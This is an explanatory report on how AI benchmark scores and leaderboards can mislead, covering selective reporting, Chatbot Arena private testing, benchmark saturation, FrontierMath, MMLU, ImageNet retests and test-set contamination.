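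The summary chart shows each year's best score as a percentage of a human score on the same test, so that different benchmarks fit on one axis. This helps readers see when AI passed the human score, but a point on the chart is not the same size as a point on the test. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The best score Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so Stanford's figure is presumably a percentage of the human score rather than of problems solved.

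Stanford takes the scores in its AI Index from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements. It assumes that company-reported results are accurate, so any overstatement carries over into the Index. It also notes that independent testers have sometimes obtained lower scores than developers reported.

### How developers' choices bias a series

A series of published scores can mislead even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose a developer tests a new model on ten benchmarks, and its true gain over the previous model is 2 points on each. If each measured gain has a standard error of 1.5 points and the developer publishes only the five largest, the published gains will average about 3.1 points. A tracker that uses these figures will overstate the model's progress by more than half.

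Developers may also report the best of several runs, the practice that worried ImageNet's organisers in the Baidu case. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 points above a typical one. This barely affects yearly comparisons if everyone always reports the best of five, but if a developer reported a single run last year and the best of five this year, about 1.2 points of the gain are spurious.

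A benchmark's record score also tends to rise when the benchmark becomes popular, because more systems take the test. If ten equally good systems take a test and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the top score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 50 such systems it will be about 2.2 points too high, so the record rises by 0.7 points although no system is better than before.

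When developers stop reporting results on a test, the line on the chart goes flat whether or not systems are still improving. If the best published accuracy on the 1,000 photographs was 90% last year and nobody publishes a score this year, systems may have stopped improving, or they may have reached 96% while developers chose to advertise their results on something harder. Ott and colleagues counted the reported results and found that many benchmarks never had enough to make a series.

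Grace's warning about selection also applies to trackers. The AI Index pointed out in 2019 that many measures of progress exist because developers can already build systems that partly solve the task, and that many areas where progress is slowest are therefore missing.

Differences in procedure add to the uncertainty. According to Stanford HAI, changing the prompt moves scores by about 4 to 5% on MMLU and about 2% on MMLU-Pro. Ten of the top fifteen models on MMLU-Pro scored between 87.0% and 87.8%, so different prompts could change their order.

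### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

These problems remain even when outsiders do the scoring, if developers can still choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, lets visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into ratings much like Elo ratings in chess.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing in secret, they also collected 5,800 random match-ups in early 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard,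 and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many versions and publish only the rating of its favourite.

How much this raises a rating is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports both a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of only about 50 from testing 20. On average, the best of 10 random draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above. The first result therefore fits a standard deviation of about 65 rating points between versions, and the second fits about 27.

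LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this spread was chosen arbitrarily. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it fades as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports the 11-point estimate if all the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes for each version, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 would come out about 14 points too high. Tied votes would make the advantage a little smaller.

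Real versions differ in quality, however. Singh and colleagues tried the strategy by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so this difference could easily be chance, as LMArena pointed out. Singh and colleagues then entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

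LMArena considers it good that developers can use the site to find their best version. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is a problem for comparing developers, because one company's rating may be for the best of 27 versions and another's for the only version it entered. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply did not address this problem.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena replies that it has published its policy since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for the AI company Cohere in early 2025. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and employs several of the researchers. They disclose this and say they began the study after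 noticing that one of their models appeared in unusually few match-ups.

Some of the disagreement is only about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimate that 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the Arena's data, while Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena replies that open models account for 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count separately 83 models whose weights are public but whose training data or code is not, and estimate that these received 29.7%. The two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

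This data is valuable because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, not the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results correlate closely with the Arena's. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how many rating points a developer would gain on the site.

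An advantage of 11 points would matter more for rankings than for the long trend. According to Stanford HAI, the top rating rose from 1,322 in 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 60 points a year. At that rate, 11 points is about two months of progress, but it is half of the 22 points that separated the top four companies in 2026.

The removal of old models may be more serious for a long series. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in match-ups, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. The Swedish chess list recalculates old programs' ratings, but a removed model's rating on the Arena stays where it was when the votes stopped. Cohere warns that such frozen ratings can distort historical rankings. LMArena has since promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer tested more than ten versions of a new model at once, LMArena also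 plans to call the model's rating provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive.

### Models and evidence that outsiders cannot see

Developers also have models they never release, and these can change the apparent speed of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an eleven-week investigation in 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, into how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

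The main published evidence is an index, modelled on Epoch AI's, that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

METR offers two possible reasons for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low. For example, if the index really rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period but the records showed only 7.4, a current rate of 14 points a year would look like a 1.9-fold increase instead of a 1.4-fold one.

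A tracker that covered only public models could easily have missed the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could be explained by one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out this explanation.

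Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it removed this evidence because it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and describes the missing material in general terms. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

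For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a private version of a report that the public can read only in redacted form. The published 1.9 is therefore not the whole basis for METR's conclusion, and readers have to trust METR's judgment about the rest. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anyone who wants to repeat the estimate next year will need the same kind of access, which Anthropic can grant or refuse.

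Released models can disappear too. Outsiders can use a closed model only while its developer keeps it available, and after that it can no longer serve as an anchor. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena may have to retire a model when its developer withdraws support. A retest can also go wrong unnoticed because, according to CodeSOTA, a company can change a model's behaviour while keeping its name.

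Anyone can store an open-weight model, which makes it a safer anchor. But the best open-weight models are usually behind the best closed ones. In March 2026 the gap on Chatbot Arena was 49 points, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate.

### The 32 tasks of the 2016 survey

Forecasts are hard to check when nobody has tested the task. In the 2016 survey for which Grace had collected tasks, AI researchers estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

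In February 2023 an analyst went through the list, looking for public evidence that an AI system had done each task. The analyst judged that 10 had happened and 22 had not, but gave a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15 for the number achieved. Some of the evidence was thin:

| Task | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance | Evidence available in 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | OpenAI's comparison of its Whisper system with professionals | Achieved |
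| Translate as well as a bilingual person | 2023 | Opinions of three bilingual friends, and continued employment of human translators | Not achieved |
| Write a school essay that earns high marks | 2023 | A teacher's low marks for two ChatGPT essays, and no reports of high ones | Not achieved |
| Explain its own play in computer games | 2026 | The analyst's own short trial with ChatGPT | Achieved |
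| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | Wins against a champion who played under heavy restrictions | Not achieved |

The analyst did not cite a test that matched the survey's description in any of these five cases. Whisper and the StarCraft program had at least been tested against skilled people, though under different conditions. For translation, essays and game explanations, the analyst relied on anecdotes and an improvised trial in which ChatGPT was asked to explain its moves in Scrabble, and then to imagine watching another program play an Atari game and describe what that program was doing.

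The wording of the tasks was also ambiguous. "The best" StarCraft players could mean professionals in general, whom the program had beaten more than half the time, or the single best player in the world. After readers objected, the analyst changed the StarCraft verdict to "not achieved" and the verdict on game explanations to "achieved", which left the total at 10.

These two changes still affected how accurate the researchers appeared to be. The analyst used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

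| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every task 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every task 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| Every task 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The researchers' score was 0.19 before the two disputed verdicts were changed. Changing them moved it by 0.02, almost as much as the 0.03 difference between the real forecasts and the version with everything 1.2 times sooner. Changing a few more verdicts could alter the conclusion about whether the researchers had expected progress too early or too late. The count of achieved tasks doesn't settle this either, since the analyst estimates that the researchers had expected about 9 by then, which is near the bottom of the range from 7 to 15.

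The missing tests also bias the verdicts towards "not achieved". The survey asked what a laboratory could do if it tried, but the analyst could count only what somebody had publicly done, and so recorded feasible tasks that nobody had attempted as "not achieved". For the school essay, a few teachers could easily have removed this uncertainty by marking a stack of essays, some by pupils and some by ChatGPT, without knowing which were which.

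## How quickly benchmarks stop being informative

Many of the tasks in the 2016 survey had no suitable test. Other tasks have one, but it produces a usable series of scores for only a few years, until developers lose interest or the best systems come close to its ceiling. Two studies have examined how common this is, one covering thousands of vision and language benchmarks up to 2022 and the other covering 60 language benchmarks that developers have used more recently.

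### Thousands of leaderboards up to 2022

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) analysed a July 2022 copy of the Papers with Code leaderboards. The number of vision and language benchmarks on the site had grown since 2013 to 3,765. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates, so almost half had too few scores to show whether progress was speeding up.

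Barbosa-Silva, Ott and colleagues (2022) posted a first version of this study in March under the same title. It covered 1,688 benchmarks, of which 66% had results from three or more dates. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?* uses these earlier figures. The share is lower in the final version because it has 2,077 more benchmarks but only 824 more with results from three or more dates.

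The researchers also sorted the curves of record scores by shape, and here the two versions differ more:

| Shape of the curve | First version (accuracy only) | Final version (all metrics) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 23 (20%) | 460 (43%) |
| Early gains, then a plateau | 81 (70%) | 378 (35%) |
| A plateau, then a jump | 11 (10%) | 241 (22%) |

The researchers wrote in March that most benchmarks quickly approached their ceilings, but by November they wrote only that a large fraction did. The final figures are more reliable because they cover 1,079 curves instead of 115, each with at least five records spread over at least a year. Some of the difference may come from the metrics, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% while some other metrics have no fixed limit.

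A plateau can have three causes: the technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the ceiling. The shape of the curve doesn't show which, because the method takes the best recorded score as the top of the scale. Ott and colleagues express each new record $R_i$ as a share of the whole rise from the first score $A$ to the last record $M$:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

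Suppose the successive records on a benchmark are 40%, 60%, 62% and 63%. The first improvement accounts for 87% of the total rise, and the next two account for 9% and 4%. The curve looks saturated, although the best system still gets 37% of the items wrong.

Missing results can also make progress on a benchmark appear to plateau. To estimate how many records Papers with Code had missed, Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random 365 of these papers, and 14 reported a record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain records, while Papers with Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because 14 is a small count, the true coverage could be between about a fifth and a half. Some benchmarks that seemed abandoned or stuck were therefore probably still in use.

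About a fifth of the curves stayed flat for a stretch and then jumped, so a forecaster who extended the flat stretch would have badly underestimated later scores. But the researchers sorted the curves with hindsight, and they give no way to tell in advance which plateaus will end in a jump.

Researchers also concentrated on a few datasets. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. When Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, 35% of the popular ones had their own leaderboard, but none of the unpopular ones did. Whether a dataset began as part of a competition made no detectable difference to its popularity. The sample is small, so these results are only weak evidence about what keeps a benchmark in use.

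### A saturation index for 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They took most of these from the technical reports of developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and kept those that at least five reports had used. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to tell apart reliably. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnated.

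Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. It divides the gap by its standard error and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the five models have identical scores, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to chance error, the index falls towards 0. The standard error has the usual form, except that it divides by the square root of the number of items, $n$, instead of by $n$ itself:

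$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shows how this works. The best model, o3, scored 99.2%, and the fifth best, Claude Opus 4, scored 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.992 \times 0.008 + 0.982 \times 0.018}{22.4}} = 0.034$$

The gap of 0.01 is 0.30 standard errors, and the index is $e^{-0.087} = 0.92$.

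Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. Highly saturated benchmarks made up 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items were more saturated, and these two relationships were the most consistent when the researchers considered many properties together.

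Several supposed safeguards made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with hidden tests were about as saturated as public ones, and those with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

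### How firm the findings are

The age trend was not statistically significant. If each of the two age groups had about 20 benchmarks, the 11.6-percentage-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 16 points. The study also compares old and new benchmarks at one point in time instead of tracking each one over time. It omits tests that saturated early and dropped out of developers' reports, which probably makes the effect of age look smaller than it is. Over 40% of the newest benchmarks were already highly saturated, which is more worrying than the age trend for anyone planning a yearly series.

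The result on private benchmarks, whose tests are hidden, is weaker still. The paper gives their number as 4 in one place and 8 in another. If they saturated at the same rate as the others, there would be a 7% chance that none of 4 had saturated, so even that outcome would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. With 8, finding none saturated would have been significant, but finding half the saturation rate of the others would not. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit from keeping tests hidden.

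The index depends on the assumption that 500 items carry as much information as 22 independent ones. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that the number of items would not dominate the result. The discount is severe compared with Miller's correction for grouped questions, which cut DROP's 9,622 questions to about 1,000. The index would cut them to 98. If all 500 problems in MATH-500 count in full, its index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which is in the low range. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it drops from 0.77 to less than 0.001. When every item counts in full, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same one of the study's five categories. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends on the discount chosen.

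The finding about test size also follows partly from the formula. If the best model scores 91% and the fifth best 89%, the index is 0.95 for a test with 500 items and 0.80 for one with 10,000. More items make a test more precise, but the study can't show that size helps tests distinguish top models for longer in any other way.

Finally, the index measures only how close the top scores are to one another. It uses the best score so far in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79%. It is among the 29, although it has stagnated by the paper's own definition.

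### MMLU

Single benchmarks show how the process unfolds. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020, with about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. Developers reported these scores:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% |

The record rose by about 17 points a year until March 2023. The last increase in the table came from a different procedure, in which Google let Gemini Ultra answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer when enough of them agreed. With one answer per question, as in GPT-4's test, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Later models raised the record by only a few points.

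MMLU stopped being informative because of errors in its answer key, not because it had too few questions. Its standard error is only about 0.25 points at a score of 90%. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error, which could put the ceiling as low as 93.5%.

The harder MMLU-Pro followed in June 2024, with up to ten options per question. GPT-4o led with 72.6%. By 2026 the scores of most top models were close together again, at around 87%.

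### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in about 14 months.

| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
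| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41, revised set |

With so few problems, chance and small corrections matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems but together solved eight, so allowing two attempts would have raised the score from 13% to 17%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisers also found a mistake in the wording of one problem, which was worth 2.1 points. They reran every model that had scored above 10%, and two of them solved the corrected version.

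OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which raises the possibility of contamination. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and contamination would push it in the opposite direction.

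Epoch AI released a revised version on 12 June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for the main score. The scores in the last two rows of the table therefore aren't directly comparable. If the revision had only dropped seven problems that GPT-5.4 Pro failed, that model's score would have risen from 38% to 44%, and corrected answers might have raised it further. Most of the jump to 97.6% is probably real progress, but measuring it requires running GPT-5.4 Pro on the revised set.

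OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 to 98% and describes the test as saturated. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the model also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. A future model can improve on the record by at most one problem.

Judging a benchmark's ceiling from current systems is risky, as an earlier attempt shows. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 32 times and pooled the results with those of other models. Together, the runs had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and the researcher guessed that endless repetition would not bring this to 70%. That estimate was for the models of the time, and later models have far exceeded it on the hardest tier.

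Epoch AI has since moved on to problems that nobody had solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Scores have plenty of room to rise, but the test faces a new risk of losing items, because once anyone publishes a proof of one of the conjectures, later models may have seen it in their training data.

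### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many disciplines, appeared in January 2025. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. When Akhtar and colleagues calculated their index, the top five models were still 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22, which is low. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

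This is a rise of 66 points in 22 months, or 3 points a month. Part of the rise comes from tools, which Claude Fable 5.2 used and the models of January 2025 did not. The highest achievable score is also uncertain. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked.

The test's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 on it in October 2026, and the model scored 68%. This score can't be added to the earlier series, because both the model and the questions differ from those behind the 74.2%. If the 1,000 questions all come unchanged from the original 2,500, the makers could extend the new series back to 2025 by scoring old models' stored answers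 to just those questions. Scores on the smaller set are less precise, with a standard error of 1.4 points at a score of 70%, compared with 0.9 for the original.

### Mastery or loss of resolution

When the best systems all score near the ceiling, they may have mastered the task, or the test may be too small, too easy or too full of errors to show the remaining differences between them. Akhtar and colleagues regard mastery as real progress and think a saturated test needs revision only if it hides such differences.

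Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, offer evidence that high scores can reflect mastery of a task. They gave nine models 100 items from each of six datasets, presenting each item in 24 ways, for example by rewording it or adding random characters. They counted a model as consistent on an item only if all 24 answers agreed. On IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the models were 95 to 97% accurate and consistent on 81 to 94% of the items. If their mistakes had fallen at random, they would have been consistent on only 33 to 54%. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92% of the variation in consistency.

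However, the comparison with random mistakes is too easy to beat, because a model that always misjudges the same 4 reviews out of 100 scores 96% and is perfectly consistent. The study also tested no closed models. One of its results supports the opposite reading. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two open models from OpenAI scored within 1 point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%, a difference the scores did not show.

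*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple model to describe how benchmarks stop distinguishing between systems. As systems improve, only the hardest items still separate them, and few experts can write those items. The paper concludes that replacing items becomes ever more expensive, but this follows from the model's assumption about costs. FrontierMath's move from problems with known answers to open conjectures is consistent with the pattern.

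Testers can find out which reading applies in several ways. The easiest is to have experts examine the items that the best systems still get wrong. If most of these items have faulty answers, like some tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct programs, the systems may have mastered everything the benchmark can fairly test. If the systems made real mistakes, the benchmark can still measure improvement.

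Adding new items of the same difficulty shows whether a benchmark was too small. If the true scores of o3 and Claude Opus 4 on problems like those in MATH-500 are 99.2% and 98.2%, about 1,000 problems per model, twice the benchmark's size, would be enough to make the gap statistically significant at the 95% level. Adding harder items shows whether the benchmark was too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but 3% on the Erdős conjectures, so a model can solve nearly all problems of one difficulty and still fail on most harder ones. Unlike mathematics, a narrow task with a natural limit, such as transcribing clear recordings of read speech, can be finished.

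Testers should also check who the test is for. A benchmark that no longer separates the best systems may still separate small or cheap ones, so a programme that tracks what a fixed budget buys can keep using it for years after leading developers stop reporting it in their announcements.

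## Retests: how much the score depends on how the test is given

Testers can measure how much a score depends on the test by holding the system fixed, changing one thing about the test, and comparing the scores. Researchers have tried new items, altered items and different scaffolds, and some have rerun the same test unchanged. The score differences range from less than 1 point to more than 20.

### New photographs for ImageNet

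By 2019 developers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers to the same ImageNet photographs, which could have inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the steps that had produced the first (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

The researchers collected photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, uploaded at around the same time as the old ones. Online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a given category, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it (its selection frequency) indicated how clear an example it was. The grids also contained some of the original photographs, so the researchers could choose new ones with a similar mix of selection frequencies. They took ten per category, 10,000 in all, and removed wrongly labelled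 pictures by hand.

They then ran more than 60 models on both sets, allowing one answer per photograph:

| Model | Old photographs | New photographs | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the Toronto network of 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the old photographs | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than chance could explain with 10,000 photographs, but the ranking hardly changed. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have fallen furthest, because their developers had the most earlier results to build on. Instead they fell slightly less than the older ones. The fitted line was

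$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

so each point gained on the old photographs was worth 1.11 points on the new. A parallel retest of CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, also lowered every score and left the order almost unchanged.

The finding that gains were larger on the new photographs depends on the scale. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 percentage points on the old set and 28.2 on the new, but in log-odds it rose by 1.32 on the old set and 1.20 on the new. On either scale, most of the progress carried over.

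Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, though they couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount. They also showed how easily a test's difficulty can shift. When they chose the pictures that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old set instead of 11.8 points lower, even though both new sets contained only correctly labelled pictures from the same pool.

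Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the fall to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. Flickr's pool contains many unclear pictures, so a new picture that eight of the ten picked is more likely to have reached that number by chance than an original with the same result. With 40 workers per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues started from an 11.7-point fall, and correcting for this bias left 3.6 points (±1.5) of it unexplained.

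The retest therefore casts doubt on the level of the scores but supports the trend. With five answers allowed per photograph, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the new photographs, close to the 89% that the 2013 contest winner had scored on the old ones. A forecaster who compared the 90% with the 89% would conclude that accuracy had barely improved in five years. Testing both systems on the same set, old or new, would show the progress clearly.

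### Altered problems and leaked answers

Mathematics problems are easier to replace than photographs, because a tester can change the wording or the numbers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained language models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. When they retested the models with new wording or new numbers, the models that had seen the test problems lost their whole advantage over those that had not.

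Unlike the ImageNet retest, this one would change the ranking, because only contaminated models lose points. But the researchers contaminated the models on purpose, so the experiment shows what a retest can detect and doesn't measure how contaminated commercial models are.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports another experiment, which measured how much contamination can add to a score. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with and without three copies of six benchmarks in the training data. The copies raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. Its score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on one set of competition problems but stayed at 77.5% on another. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, higher than the contaminated one.

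A retest of current coding models used DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the results of running two models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, a fall of 15.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%.

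The researchers suggest that developers had fitted their models too closely to the original tasks. That is plausible, but the altered tasks may also be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. Testing a model that nobody could have tuned to the original tasks would help to separate the two explanations. The difference between the two falls is too small to interpret with only 89 tasks.

The same researchers found more direct evidence in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, including one with its original spelling mistake, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base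 reproduced 9% and 0.8%, respectively.

To correct for leaks, the researchers counted every leaked item as a wrong answer. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

This correction is too severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, the correction cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the problems had not leaked, so ERNIE must have solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leak added about 5 points to the score, not the 74 that the correction removed. The true effect could be larger, since ERNIE may have memorised some problems without reciting them.

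### Prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets

The way a simple question-and-answer test is given usually has little effect on the score. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, using several prompts and temperatures (settings that control how random a model's answers are). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. Testers also use different software to extract the chosen letter from a model's reply, and Epoch AI did not measure the effect of this separately.

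Developers' own GPQA scores have mostly been close to Epoch AI's. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

Even the programming interface used to connect to a model can affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one.

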